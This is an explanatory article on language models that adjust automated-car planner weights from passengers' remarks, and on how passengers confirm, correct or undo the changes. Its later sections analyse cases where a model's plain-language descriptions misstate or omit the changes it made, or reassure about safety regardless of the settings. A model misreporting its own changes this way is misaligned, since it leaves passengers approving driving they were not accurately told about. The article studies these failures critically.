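# Human confirmation of driving-planner changes proposed by a language model

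## Planner settings and how a language model comes to change them

The software that drives an automated car includes a motion planner, which repeatedly computes the path and speed the car will follow over the next few seconds. The planner's settings are adjustable numbers that affect how briskly the car accelerates, how sharply it turns, and how much risk it accepts in traffic. Researchers have recently begun to use language models to change these settings in response to ordinary remarks. For example, when a passenger says "I'm feeling dizzy", the model suggests new numbers and the car drives more gently.

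A passenger's remark can mean several things, and a language model can misread it. In at least one recent design, the car therefore describes the proposed change in everyday words and applies it to the planner only after the passenger agrees. How useful that agreement is depends on what the planner's numerical settings do, and the passenger never sees them.

### How weights make a driving style

A planner compares candidate trajectories, each consisting of a path and the speed along it. A formula called the cost function gives every candidate a score, and the planner chooses the one with the lowest score. The score is a sum of penalties, one for each thing the designers care about, and each penalty has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts.

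In this example, a car comes up behind a slow delivery van. Trajectory A passes the van, while trajectory B slows down and stays behind it. The numbers below are invented. The reference speed in the first row is the speed the planner holds when nothing prevents it.

| | A: pass the van | B: stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for missing the reference speed | 1 | 6 |
| Penalty for steering | 6 | 1 |
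| Penalty for collision risk | 2 | 1 |
| Total with weights 2, 1 and 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Total with weights 2, 3 and 1 | 22 | 16 |

The car passes when the steering weight is 1 and stays behind when it is 3, although nothing on the road has changed and nobody told the planner not to overtake. The switch comes at 1.8, so raising the weight from 1 to 1.7 would not change which of these two trajectories the planner chooses, but raising it further to 1.9 would. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the choice, since doubling all three doubles both totals and leaves their order unchanged.

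Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, a simulation study from TU Delft, use a cost function of this build with more terms:

S_k = ω_t·C_tracking + ω_s·C_speed + ω_st·C_steering + C_control + C_risk

S_k is the total for candidate k, each C is a penalty, and each ω is a weight. The tracking term penalises drifting sideways from a reference path, the speed term penalises departures from the reference speed, and the steering term penalises large steering angles. C_control has two weights of its own, one for acceleration and one for quick steering movements. C_risk multiplies the estimated probability of a collision by an adjustable weight, and adds a very large fixed penalty once that probability passes a threshold. The language model in this system can change six weights and the reference speed, but not the fixed penalty.

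### Planning a few seconds at a time

Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way to use such a cost function. The controller starts from the car's current position and speed, uses a model of the vehicle to predict where different control inputs would lead over a short horizon, and looks for the sequence of inputs with the lowest total cost. It applies the first step of that sequence, then plans again from the car's new position and speed. An MPC problem usually also has constraints, such as a top speed or the edge of the road. The weights in the cost function trade one aim against another, but a plan that breaks a constraint is ruled out even if its total cost is low.

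Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, is the variant in the Delft study. It replaces the search for one best sequence with sampling and averaging:

1. Take the current plan and make many random variations of it, K in all.
2. Run each variation through the vehicle model to get a trajectory.
3. Score each trajectory with the cost function, which gives the totals S_1 to S_K.
4. Turn each total into a share, large for cheap trajectories and small for expensive ones.
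5. Average the control sequences according to their shares, apply the first action, and start again.

The shares come from this formula:

w_k = (1/η)·exp(−(S_k − ρ)/β)

The share of sample k is w_k, and S_k is its total cost. The symbol ρ stands for the lowest cost among all the samples, so the cheapest one has an exponent of zero. The temperature β, a positive number, sets how strict the averaging is. The constant η makes the shares add up to one. (The literature calls the w_k weights too. They are a different thing from the weights in the cost function, which is why "share" is the safer word.)

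If the only two samples were the van trajectories, with totals of 10 and 14, a β of 2 would give passing a share of 88% and staying behind 12%. Raising the steering weight to 3 would cut passing's share to 5%. With the original steering weight and a β of 20, the shares would be 55% and 45%. Averaging a pass with a follow would make an absurd manoeuvre, but the samples are variations on one current plan, so most of the trajectories being averaged are similar.

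The overall size of the weights now matters too, which it did not when the planner picked the lowest-cost candidate. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, which makes the average favor low-cost candidates more strongly. For a related reason, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues rescale the language model's numbers by their mean to keep the cost terms in a range where the controller stays stable. Their planner repeats its cycle every 100 milliseconds. The language model runs outside that cycle, only when a new request or scene calls for it, so it changes how the planner scores trajectories but does not steer the car directly.

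### Why engineers fix the numbers and passengers cannot

Engineers normally choose the settings before a car goes into service. They try values, adjust them based on how the car drives, and then fix them. The Delft paper describes this as typical practice and notes its drawback: the car drives the same way in dense traffic and on empty roads, and whether its passenger is late or feels ill.

There are reasons to freeze the settings. The terms interact, so a change meant for comfort can alter when the car yields or overtakes, as the steering weight did with the van. Changing a setting also creates a combination of values that nobody has tested.

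Giving passengers direct control of the planner's settings would not help them. In the Delft planner, the hand-tuned nominal weight is 300 for lane tracking and 0.1 for steering rate. This does not make lane tracking 3,000 times as important, because the weights also compensate for the units and typical sizes of the quantities they multiply. Production-scale software has more settings. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Apollo, an open-source automated driving system with four weights in its speed optimiser, four more in its path optimiser, and limits on acceleration and sideways movement. One of the weights penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Raising it makes the ride smoother but may make the car slower to respond. A passenger can reliably report that she feels sick,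 but she has no way of knowing whether to adjust the settings for jerk, acceleration, steering rate or speed.

Before language models, researchers collected users' judgements so that users did not have to adjust the settings themselves. *ChatMPC* (Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii, 2023) describes methods that run a controller under two configurations, show the user both behaviours and keep the one the user prefers, repeating until the settings converge. It also cites a method that gathers ratings by questionnaire every few days. These methods have the advantage of letting people judge real behaviour, but they are slow and tiring. A spoken remark takes the passenger almost no effort, but something has to interpret it.

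### Settings, manoeuvres or the wheel

Language models enter driving systems at different depths, and the depth decides what a person could sensibly confirm.

In the design most relevant to confirmation, the model sets planner settings and an ordinary planner drives the car. The settings stay in force after the moment that prompted them. Miyaoka and colleagues note that, for controllers generally, a goal or a trajectory ends with the run, but a changed specification carries over to the next one. Any mistake in the specification therefore carries over too. There is also time to ask the passenger to confirm a change, since the ride can continue under the old settings while they consider the new ones.

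Other systems have the model pick a manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lanes. DiLu, cited in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (Baumann, Hu and colleagues, 2025), uses a cloud model to choose among discrete actions on a simulated highway and review its own earlier decisions. A passenger could in principle approve a lane change, but the gap may have closed by the time she answers. Some recent work falls between the two designs. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, the model writes short programs that control which of several MPC planners runs when. Seegert, Moller and Betz (2026) built a co-pilot that sorts passengers' questions and commands by intent and maps them to valid interactions with the modules of Autoware, another open-source driving system.

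A language model can also drive the car directly. Chip.pl's *Modele językowe dostały do prowadzenia prawdziwy samochód* (2026) describes an experiment in which four general-purpose models received camera images from a real car and issued steering and speed commands, while a human sat ready to brake. The course was about 130 metres long and marked out with cones. GPT-5.6 Sol covered about 6% of it in three attempts, and Grok 4.6 covered about 11% in its best run. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from run to run but did not finish. Only GPT-6 Astra completed the course, on its second attempt, covering 134.7 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, or roughly 1.5 kilometres an hour. The organisers did not present the experiment as proof that such models are ready for the road. This design leaves little for a person to confirm, because nobody can approve a stream of steering commands one at a time and there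 is no standing set of numbers for the car to display.

### How language came to adjust the planner

The systems from 2023 and 2024 are history by now, but each settled something that later designs kept or had to repair.

ChatMPC was a simulated cleaning robot that passed two kinds of obstacle, a vase and a toy. Its language component was modest. A model turned the user's sentence into a numerical summary of its meaning, and a classifier assigned that summary to one of four outcomes: more or less distance from the vase, more or less distance from the toy. The outcome then halved or doubled one number, γ, for that type of obstacle. This γ was part of a constraint and not a weight:

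h_next ≥ (1 − γ)·h_now

Here h is the robot's clearance from the obstacle. With the parameter at its starting value of 0.4, the robot could use up at most 40% of its clearance in each 0.2-second step. The prompt "Separate from the vase" lowered this limit to 20%, and over successive runs the path moved away from the vase and towards the toy, as the user had requested. The user watched the robot and then commented, with no approval step in between. The classifier had no "none of these" outcome, so an unrelated remark, such as one about the weather, would also have changed a parameter.

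*Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) gave the model far more freedom. GPT-4o-mini could write the code of a new cost function when the user asked for a new task, and for a change of style it rated the importance of each existing term from 0 to 10. The system divided each rating by the average rating to get the term's weight. *Hey Robot!* used ratings because language models handle numbers unreliably, and the Delft system later adopted a similar scale. Collision avoidance stayed in constraints outside the cost function. A style change took about 3 seconds to reach the robot, and a new cost function took about 7.

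The component tests ran each prompt ten times, and most prompts succeeded every time. When told to maximise the distance to the nearest human, the model once wrote a cost function that minimised it. "Be smoother" failed in two of its ten runs. The model raised the ratings for gentle acceleration and turning, but it raised the ratings for path-following by more, so the smoothness weights did not go up once the ratings were divided by their average. For example, if five ratings all stand at 5, every weight is 1. If the two smoothness ratings then rise to 6 and the two path ratings rise to 9, the average becomes 7 and the smoothness weights fall to 6/7.

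The corridor simulations also produced an unexpected result. "Drive carefully" cut the robot's average speed from 2.49 to 1.38 metres per second and made its movements much gentler, with no collisions in ten runs, but the average closest approach to a pedestrian shrank from 0.22 to 0.15 metres. The prompt had not mentioned distance. Whether a slow pass at 15 centimetres counts as careful depends on what the user meant, and in this system the user could clarify that only after the robot had gone past, by making another request. For the smoothness failures, the paper similarly suggests trying again or being more specific.

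Cui and colleagues at Purdue University, who developed Talk2Drive, ran field tests with a full-size car. According to Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows*, speech recognition picked up a passenger's command, and language models in the cloud interpreted it using traffic rules, weather and sensor data. The models then generated instructions for the drive-by-wire system, the electronic link to the car's throttle, brakes and steering. The commands ranged from "drive faster" to a remark about motion sickness. Tech Brew (2024) reported that most of the testing took place at a proving ground in Indiana where the vehicles could reach highway speeds. The models produced instructions for the vehicle, which are broader than a new set of planner weights.

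In an abstract for a talk on the same group's research, Wang (2025) reports that human intervention fell by up to 76.9% and describes a memory module that adapts the control strategy to people's feedback. People intervene and give feedback after the car has acted. The 76.9% figure is a best case, and a count of interventions may miss model errors that didn't bother people enough for them to intervene.

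In 2025, Baumann and colleagues moved the model on board and also used it to check the car's behaviour. One module compares about two seconds of driving data with the human's instruction and decides whether the car is complying. If not, it writes a correction in plain language, and another module turns the correction into new MPC weights and constraints, which go straight to the controller. The human gives the instruction but has no approval step. The compressed seven-billion-parameter model that fits the on-board computer judged compliance correctly in 87% of 1,600 test cases and took about 5.5 seconds to respond.

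The team measured how well the new settings worked in simulation and showed examples on a one-tenth-scale car. Averaged over four kinds of instruction, the same compressed model brought the driving 46.8% closer to the request than the default settings did. For "Reduce jerkyness!", however, it did about 3% worse than the defaults, and a smaller model without extra training or reference hints raised the acceleration error from 1.5 to 11.8 metres per second squared. Baumann and colleagues warn that their runs are not deterministic and that single values need caution. This could explain the 3% difference but is unlikely to explain the eightfold rise. They rely on the controller's constraints for safety, but the language model can also change some of those constraints, including the speed limits and the buffer at the road boundary. The controller could therefore obey all its constraints and still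 drive unsafely if the model set them badly.

Bi and colleagues' 2026 system instead limits the model to classifying a command as aggressive, normal or conservative, then loads a matching set of Apollo planning parameters prepared beforehand. The researchers built these sets by varying the parameters in simulation, recording the resulting lane changes, and clustering and ranking them by intensity. To help the model interpret indirect remarks, the system adds the three most similar examples from a stored collection to the prompt. This improved interpretation most for commands that did not name a style. The model can still select the wrong style, but it cannot produce a combination of parameter values that nobody has looked at. The three styles are too coarse for someone who wants quick acceleration and gentle steering. The example commands also came from eight language models rather than passengers,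 and people in a moving car may phrase things differently.

The Delft study keeps the finer control by having GPT-4o-mini choose each weight separately. Unlike the earlier systems, it also requires the user to accept a plain-language description before the new settings take effect.

### Cars on sale

Judging by Mercedes-Benz, voice control in production cars has mostly covered features less consequential than driving style. PYMNTS's *Mercedes Hopes to Woo Motorists With In-Car Conversational AI* (2026) reports on the carmaker's partnership with Liquid AI, whose models run on the device rather than in the cloud. The stated aim is to let drivers adjust features such as heating and infotainment by conversation, and expressly not to have AI do the driving. If the system mishears a request for heat, the driver can correct it within a minute, so it has little need to ask for confirmation first.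 This one example does not show whether other manufacturers' cars already take spoken requests about driving style, or whether they would ask the driver to confirm them.

The idea reached a wider engineering readership in August 2026, when IEEE Spectrum ran a short piece on backseat-driving an autonomous vehicle as one might with a human driver. AInauten's *Self-Driving Cars Could Someday Take Requests* reproduces the opening of that piece and adds that the approach is interesting for robotaxi operators but still far from a production car. It says the open question is what limit to set when a passenger's preference conflicts with the safety margin.

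## How a proposed change is restated, corrected and confirmed

In 2026 two research groups described driving systems that check with the passenger before acting on a remark. The Delft system describes how the car's driving would change and waits for the passenger to accept. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) presents a simulated taxi that instead repeats the request back as one of three fixed commands. In both systems the passenger hears a restatement, an everyday description of either her request or the proposal (the new settings not yet in force). If she objects, the Delft system makes and describes a new proposal, and this confirmation loop repeats until she accepts.

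### What the language model receives and returns

Each time the Delft system calls its language model, the model receives a written description of the scene, the current weights and reference speed, any words from the passenger, and the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. A standing instruction precedes this input and gives the permitted speed range, a line or two on what each of the six adjustable weights does, and four rules of thumb. One rule is that a car that needs strong acceleration should have a higher weight on speed and a lower one on acceleration.

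The answer has to contain four parts in this order:

1. Intention: a paragraph on what the passenger wants and how the cost terms should serve it.
2. Weights: an integer rating for each of the six, including those that stay the same.
3. Reference speed, in metres per second.
4. Description: the changes in simple terms, without mention of weights, parameters or cost.

The order matters because a language model writes from start to finish, and each part can draw on the text before it. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues put the intention first so that the model reasons about the request before it picks numbers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The description comes last, after the model has chosen the numbers, but the model still writes it as free text, and no program calculates it from the settings.

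Software then splits up the model's answer, holding the numbers for later and showing the passenger only the description. She doesn't see the intention paragraph, although it records how the model interpreted her request.

### From ratings to weights

The table lists the six weights, the values an expert chose for smooth and safe driving, and the description the model is given of what raising each weight does.

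| Weight | Effect of a higher value, as explained to the model | Expert's value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, ω_s | holds the reference speed more firmly | 2.2 |
| Acceleration, ω_a | smoother but less reactive | 0.5 |
| Steering rate, ω_str | smoother steering | 0.1 |
| Steering angle, ω_st | prefers driving straight | 2.0 |
| Lane tracking, ω_t | resists leaving the lane centre | 300 |
| Collision risk, ω_soft | more conservative | 100 |

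Written out, the risk term is:

C_risk = ω_soft·P + ω_hard·[1 if P is above 0.05, otherwise 0]

P is the estimated probability that the car collides with any other road user at a given moment of the candidate trajectory. The planner estimates a probability for each road user and combines them as if they were independent, so P = 1 − (1 − P_1)·(1 − P_2) for two vehicles. If each vehicle poses a 3% risk, P is 5.9%. The fixed penalty ω_hard then applies because P is above the 5% threshold, even though each vehicle's own risk is below it. A passenger's remark can change the penalty for a 2% risk, but not the 5% threshold.

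A formula turns the model's ratings, which go up to 10, into weights:

ω = ω̂·λ/λ̄

Here λ is the rating for one term, λ̄ is the mean of all six ratings, and ω̂ is the expert's value from the table. The ratings and the division by their mean come from *Hey Robot!*. Another reason for using whole numbers, given in the Delft study, is that models split decimal numbers into fragments in ways that distort them, and are better at ranking. The factor ω̂ is new and lets the model rate lane tracking and steering rate on the same scale, even though their weights differ widely in size.

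Dividing by the mean keeps the controller stable and also makes the expert's tuning the neutral point, because six equal ratings reproduce it exactly, whether they are all 3 or all 8. But the six multipliers λ/λ̄ always average one, so the model cannot raise all six weights at once. Suppose all ratings stand at 5 and the model raises collision risk to 10. The mean becomes 5.83, the collision weight goes to 171 instead of 200, and the other five weights each fall by 14%, including the penalties on hard acceleration and quick steering. A request for caution could therefore slightly reduce the penalties on abrupt manoeuvres, unless the model raises those ratings too.

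The model gives the reference speed directly in metres per second, without this arithmetic, because a model can produce sensible values for a quantity with a physical meaning, as Martinez-Baselga and colleagues found with the robot.

The prompt allows ratings from 0 to 10, but the accompanying text defines the scale as 1 to 10. A rating of 0 would remove a term, and if that term were collision risk, the planner would not account for any risk below 5%. The lowest rating in the reported results is 2, so this did not arise in the experiments, but an implementation would have to specify whether 0 is allowed.

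### "I am running super late, be super fast"

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues include four dialogues from their simulated tests, in which the car has to merge into a lane of moving traffic. In one, the user says "I am running super late, be super fast". The model's reply describes quicker acceleration, sharper turns, faster lane changes and a higher target speed, while still considering safety. It ends with a question about whether this is what the user intended. The user says no and tells the model to keep the driving safe because there is a lot of traffic.

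The system adds this objection to the conversation and has the model redo all four parts of the task with its rejected answer in view. The ratings below are published, and those for the first proposal come from the experiment in which the same request was given on its own. The weights follow from the formula.

| Setting | First proposal: rating | Weight | After the objection: rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
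| Speed | 7 | 3.30 | 5 | 2.06 |
| Acceleration | 3 | 0.32 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Steering rate | 4 | 0.086 | 5 | 0.094 |
| Steering angle | 4 | 1.71 | 5 | 1.88 |
| Lane tracking | 5 | 321 | 6 | 338 |
| Collision risk | 5 | 107 | 7 | 131 |
| Reference speed | | 15 m/s | | 12 m/s |

The collision rating rises by 40%, but the collision weight rises by only 22% because the mean also rises. The speed weight drops from 50% above the expert's value to 6% below it.

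The change in reference speed, from 54 to about 43 kilometres an hour, probably matters more than any of the weight changes. If the speed penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, as it did in *Hey Robot!*, the penalty for a car travelling at 10 metres per second would be 3.30 × 5², or about 83, under the first proposal and 2.06 × 2², or about 8, under the corrected one. Lowering the reference speed without changing the speed weight of 3.30 would reduce the penalty to about 13.

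According to the second description, the car will drive faster than before but put safety first in the heavy traffic, and the target speed has gone up slightly. The new target is 3 metres per second lower than the one the user refused, so the description makes sense only if "before" means the settings still in force. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues do not give the speed in force then, though the gentler requests in their tests all led to 10 metres per second. A user who compared the new target with the refused proposal would have thought it had gone up when it had gone down.

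The planner keeps its old settings until the user explicitly accepts the new ones, so a rejected proposal never affects how the vehicle drives. Each published dialogue ends after the second description, before the user accepts the change.

In all four examples, the user's correction changes her mind, adds a condition or presses harder for the same thing. The dizzy passenger, offered gentler turns, replies that she is feeling better and the car can drive normally. The user who asked for conservative driving replies that it should not be too slow. The loop handles these refinements well in the examples, but the model never plainly misreads the first remark. The examples therefore give little evidence of how the loop handles a proposal that does not match what the user meant. The study reports no trial with participants.

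### Correcting the car after the change

A passenger may accept the description of a change and then dislike the ride. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that explanations written by language models can be unfaithful, and they do not claim to have solved this. To limit the harm, they rely on a second loop, in which the passenger can comment at any time after the new settings take effect. Comments join the same conversation, so the passenger can refer back to earlier changes, for instance by asking to keep the smoother steering but make the car more responsive. According to the system overview, a comment made on the road leads to a new proposal that the passenger must again approve.

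In this second loop she judges the car's motion, which she can feel, instead of a forecast of it. The drawback is that the car has already driven under the settings she objects to.

The researchers tested the same pairs of remarks both ways, with the second remark either correcting a proposal or following after deployment. They found the resulting settings similar and concluded that both routes work. This is fair for the weights, since no rating differs by more than one point within any pair. The exception is the reference speed in the "super late" pair. The plea for safety lowered it to 12 metres per second when made before deployment, but left it at 15 and changed only the weights when made afterwards. The study does not explain this difference. The model may have treated 15 as a suggestion until it was in force and as an established value after that, but this is a guess based on one published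 result for each route.

### A menu of three commands

The taxi in Braoui and colleagues' simulation gives its passenger far less to choose from. It drives on a road with one lane in each direction and controls only its speed. Two driving policies, which the researchers trained by trial and error in the simulator, do the driving: one favours progress and the other comfort, and both obey a command to stop. Speech recognition software turns the passenger's words into text. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, must then reduce the text to one of three instructions (drive faster, drive more carefully, or stop) and put it into a fixed question:

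"You want me to [action], is this correct?"

The model may not offer alternatives or add anything else. The dizzy passenger would presumably hear that she wants the car to drive more carefully. The software maps the instruction to 0, 1 or 2, and this number selects the driving behaviour.

The closed menu makes the restatement easy to check by machine. A few lines of code can confirm that the question contains exactly one permitted action and that the number sent to the car matches that action. No such test exists for a paragraph about sharper turns and quicker reactions. The menu's behaviours are also few enough to examine in advance, and Braoui and colleagues ran each of their two policies through 25 simulated episodes with varying traffic. Six ratings from 1 to 10 allow a million combinations, not counting the reference speed, which is too many to test them all.

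The Delft dialogues include requests that the menu cannot express. "Be super fast" and "keep it safe though" cannot both be in force, because the model has to pick one command. "You can drive normally" has no entry, since the only choices are faster, more careful and stationary. The menu also cannot accommodate the passenger who wants smooth steering and a responsive engine.

The labels are also less specific than they sound. "Drive more carefully" selects the comfort policy, whose training differed from the fast policy's mainly in a penalty on jerk and a smaller reward for speed. A passenger who wants more distance to the car in front and one who wants gentler braking would both answer yes to the same question and get the same ride.

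The model also has no "none of these" option. If a passenger says "take the next exit", it must choose one of the three commands. ChatMPC lacked this option too, but in the taxi the passenger at least hears the odd confirmation question and can refuse.

### The request or its consequences

The taxi's question is about what the passenger wants, so she can answer it at once without knowing how the car works. To judge the Delft description, she has to imagine the drive, because it describes what the car will do.

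Restating the request guards against mishearing more directly than describing the future driving does. *Vision and Language* (2026), a paper on language in driving safety, warns that a transcription error in a spoken interface can change an instruction from what the passenger meant without her noticing. A question that repeats the instruction reveals the error, while a description of future driving reveals it only if the misheard word changes the description enough to sound wrong.

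Describing the consequences of a change can reveal its trade-offs. The late passenger asked for speed and learned that she would also get sharper turns. If the taxi had only asked whether she wanted to go faster, she would have agreed without hearing about the sharper turns, and her agreement would have covered whatever the fast policy did.

Braoui and colleagues' system gives the passenger some of the missing information later, during the drive. A second language model looks at the car's current action and surroundings and decides whether the action conflicts with the passenger's confirmed request for a safety reason. If it does, a third model explains why to the passenger. For example, a passenger who asked for speed and feels the car slow down might be told that a traffic light is coming up. The researchers judged these explanations by reading examples, and found them most useful when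 the car delayed or overrode a request and of little value for small changes of speed. Readers should be cautious about the explanations, because in one printed example the car says it is accelerating to merge with traffic, although it is on a simulated road where it has a single lane and cannot change lanes.

A designer could restate both the request and the proposed change. The Delft model already describes the request in its intention paragraph, but a passenger would need a version without the discussion of cost terms. A combined restatement might be: "You're in a hurry, so I'd aim for 54 kilometres an hour and corner harder. All right?"

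That sentence contains a number, unlike the Delft descriptions. The instruction to avoid technical details makes sense for steering-rate penalties, but speed is the one planner setting that ordinary people already use. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance systems, has a defined term for the maximum speed a driver sets. If the description had included "43 kilometres an hour", the passenger who was running late would not have had to work out what "slightly increased" referred to. The ban on jargon didn't fully work, either. A user who says "Be conservative" is told that the car will reduce "speed tracking", which is the name of a cost term and could easily be mistaken for a kind of surveillance.

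More detail takes longer to hear. The first "super late" description, with its closing question, is 60 words long and takes about 24 seconds to speak at 150 words a minute, while the taxi's question takes about four.

### Yes, no and silence

Designers of telephone booking systems faced the same choice decades ago. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook chapter, distinguishes explicit confirmation ("Is that correct?") from implicit confirmation, where the system includes its understanding in the next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" An explicit question makes errors easy to correct, since the user need only say no, but it is slow and awkward. A system can therefore vary its behaviour with its confidence in what it heard. When confidence is lowest, it tells the user that it did not understand. As confidence rises, it confirms explicitly,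 then implicitly, and finally not at all.

Both driving systems confirm explicitly every time. Neither prompt provides a response for requests the model cannot interpret, or a way to clarify what the passenger meant before making a proposal. The confidence scheme would not transfer directly, because it depends on the speech recogniser's confidence in the words. The recogniser can transcribe "I'm feeling dizzy" with high confidence even if the language model then chooses the wrong acceleration weight for a dizzy passenger.

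Implicit confirmation also works differently in a car. The traveller to Shanghai has to answer the next question and can object while doing so, but a passenger who hears "I'll drive more gently from now on" has no question to answer. If the car then makes the change, it treats her silence as consent, even though she may have been asleep or on the phone.

The Delft design rules this out by requiring explicit acceptance, so silence leaves the old settings in place. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues do not state how long a proposal stays open, whether a yes still counts two minutes later in different traffic, or how the software recognises an acceptance. For example, "Yes, but not too fast" could reasonably end the loop or start another round.

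In the printed dialogues, each "no" comes with a reason or a new wish that the model can use to revise its answer. A bare "no" would show only that the last answer was wrong. Speech recognisers also have more trouble with corrections than with ordinary sentences, Jurafsky and Martin report, because frustrated people speak louder, more slowly and with exaggerated emphasis.

Braoui and colleagues do not describe what the taxi does if the passenger says no or does not answer. This matters most for the stop command, which they intend for emergencies, because by their account the model always asks for confirmation before the car acts on any request. A passenger who shouts "stop!" would have to confirm that she meant it, and the published design does not specify whether the car keeps driving if she says nothing more.

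### Taking a change back

For driver assistance systems, UNECE defines an override as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering. An override works immediately and needs no interpretation. But it requires controls such as pedals, which a robotaxi passenger may not have. It also counters the car's action only temporarily and does not reverse planner settings changed by an earlier remark.

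In the Delft system, the passenger undoes a change by talking to the language model again, and its new proposal may not restore the car's earlier behaviour. When "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally" followed the dizziness request after deployment, the model rated speed 7 and everything else 5. Under the formula, these ratings put the speed weight 31% above the expert's value and the other five weights 6% below theirs. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe this as recovering nominal behaviour with more emphasis on speed, though six equal ratings would have recovered it exactly. The same sentence used as a correction before deployment gave a third result, with the speed weight 20% higher and the acceleration penalty 20% lower.

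Some changes should expire without anyone asking. *doPlan* (2026), a dataset paper on driving instructions with several stages, proposes giving each instruction a life cycle in which its parts can be pending, active, completed or invalidated as the drive goes on. Applied to planner settings, this would mean that "there is a lot of traffic" should stop affecting the settings when the road clears, and a passenger's hurry should stop affecting them when her trip ends. The Delft system has no such expiry. A new scene can prompt a new proposal, but the remark about traffic stays in the conversation that the model reads each time. The system's paper does not specify when that conversation ends or whether the settings carry over to the next passenger.

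Neither group describes a plain undo command. One would be easy to add to the Delft planner, because six weights and a speed fully define its driving style. The car could store the last accepted set and restore it on request, without a language model having to interpret "normally".

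## Whether the plain description matches the numbers and the driving

A passenger in the Delft system approves a paragraph of English, but the planner receives seven numbers. Her approval covers the drive she gets only if the paragraph correctly describes both the settings the car will apply and their effect on the road. The model could misdescribe its own numbers, or describe them correctly but be wrong about how the car will behave in traffic. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues publish ratings, descriptions and driving measurements for their test requests, so a reader can check each step.

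### One rating, four collision weights

The language model rated collision risk 5 for each of the four requests below. Each rating is divided by the mean of the six ratings for that request, so the 5 becomes a different weight each time. The weights in the table were calculated from the published ratings and do not appear in the study.

| Request | Mean of the six ratings | Collision weight | Speed weight | Collision weight ÷ speed weight | Reference speed |
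|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's values | | 100 | 2.20 | 45 | |
| "I'm feeling dizzy" | 5.83 | 86 | 1.89 | 45 | 10 m/s |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally" | 5.33 | 94 | 2.89 | 32 | 10 m/s |
| "I am running super late, be super fast" | 4.67 | 107 | 3.30 | 32 | 15 m/s |
| "We are very late, please be quick" | 4.33 | 115 | 4.57 | 25 | 20 m/s |

The passenger in the greatest hurry has the highest collision weight, so her car is the most careful by that measure alone. The model cut her comfort ratings to 2 and 3, which lowered the mean and gave more relative weight to collision risk, whose rating stayed at 5. The dizzy passenger's comfort ratings went up, so her collision weight fell to 14% below the expert's value.

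The ratio of the two weights, which determines how much collision risk the planner will accept for more speed, gives the opposite ranking. Suppose one trajectory has a speed penalty 1 lower than another's but a collision risk 3 percentage points higher. Both stay below the 5% threshold and are otherwise equal. With the dizzy passenger's settings, the added risk raises the total penalty by 0.03 × 86, or 2.6, and the added speed lowers it by 1.9, so the planner chooses the safer trajectory. With the very late passenger's settings, the risk adds 3.5 and the speed subtracts 4.6, so it chooses the riskier one. The two trajectories would tie at an added risk of 2.2 percentage points with the dizzy passenger's settings and 4 with the very late passenger's.

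The collision weight by itself still matters. If two trajectories are equally fast and smooth and differ only in risk, the very late passenger's car favours the safer one more strongly, because MPPI's averaging responds to the absolute difference in cost. If the riskier trajectory is also faster, her car is more likely to take it. Judging how cautious the new settings are requires both comparisons, and even those may not be enough. In a separate ramp-merge test, the car collided under settings whose collision weight works out to exactly 100, the same as the expert's.

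The reference speed adds to this effect, since the very late passenger's is twice the dizzy passenger's. In the merging test, both cars averaged roughly 3.5 metres per second. If the speed penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, speeding up from 3.5 to 4.5 metres per second reduces it by 6.5 times as much under the very late settings as under the dizzy ones. The penalty for the same collision risk is only 1.35 times as large.

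The late passenger is told that the car will "still be cautious about safety" but that driving faster takes priority. The description doesn't include a speed, although the target of 20 metres per second is 72 kilometres an hour, compared with 36 for the dizzy passenger. It is also unclear which settings the description refers to. In the printed dialogue, the user makes the "very late" request twice, but in the list of test requests the first is "I am running late", for which the model chose 15 metres per second and a collision rating of 6. If the description refers to those settings, the ratio would be 39 instead of 25, which is still below the expert's 45.

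The phrase "cautious about safety" is always true in some sense, because the fixed penalty for risks above 5% stays in place whatever the passenger asks for. Seven of the eight printed descriptions mention safety, and the exception is the one for the dizzy passenger. Because the reassurance fits nearly every proposal, a passenger can't use it to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

### Missing changes and extra ones

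Most of the descriptions get the direction of the main changes right. The dizzy passenger is told that the car will turn more gently and avoid sudden acceleration and braking. Her settings raise the penalties on acceleration and on quick steering by 20% each, and the penalty on large steering angles by 3%. The description omits the 14% drops in the weights for lane tracking and collision risk. It's debatable whether it should mention them, because the speed weight also drops by 14%, which keeps the balance between speed and risk that the expert set.

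When she then says that she feels better and the car can drive normally, the model generates a corrected proposal with the description "quicker acceleration and steering". The proposal sets the acceleration penalty 20% below the expert's value, which fits the description. But it sets both steering weights to the expert's values, so the steering is quicker only compared with the proposal she has just refused. If the car had been driving on the expert's settings until then, its steering weights would not change.

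The user who asked for conservative driving and then objected to going too slowly is told that the car will not sacrifice speed tracking. A listener might reasonably expect a higher speed. The correction raised the speed rating from 4 to 5, but the corrected speed weight is 6% below the expert's, and the reference speed is 10 metres per second, the same as in the run where the model received only "Be conservative".

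Part of the problem is that the model writes its description before the software turns the ratings into weights. At that point it has a rating of 5 for collision risk, not a weight of 86 or 115. To describe the weights correctly, it would have to average its six ratings and compare the results with the expert's values, and the prompt doesn't include an instruction to do so.

### A smoother ride with quicker steering

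The merging tests show how the car drove under each group of settings. The figures are averages over the manoeuvre, and the one for acceleration counts braking as well as speeding up.

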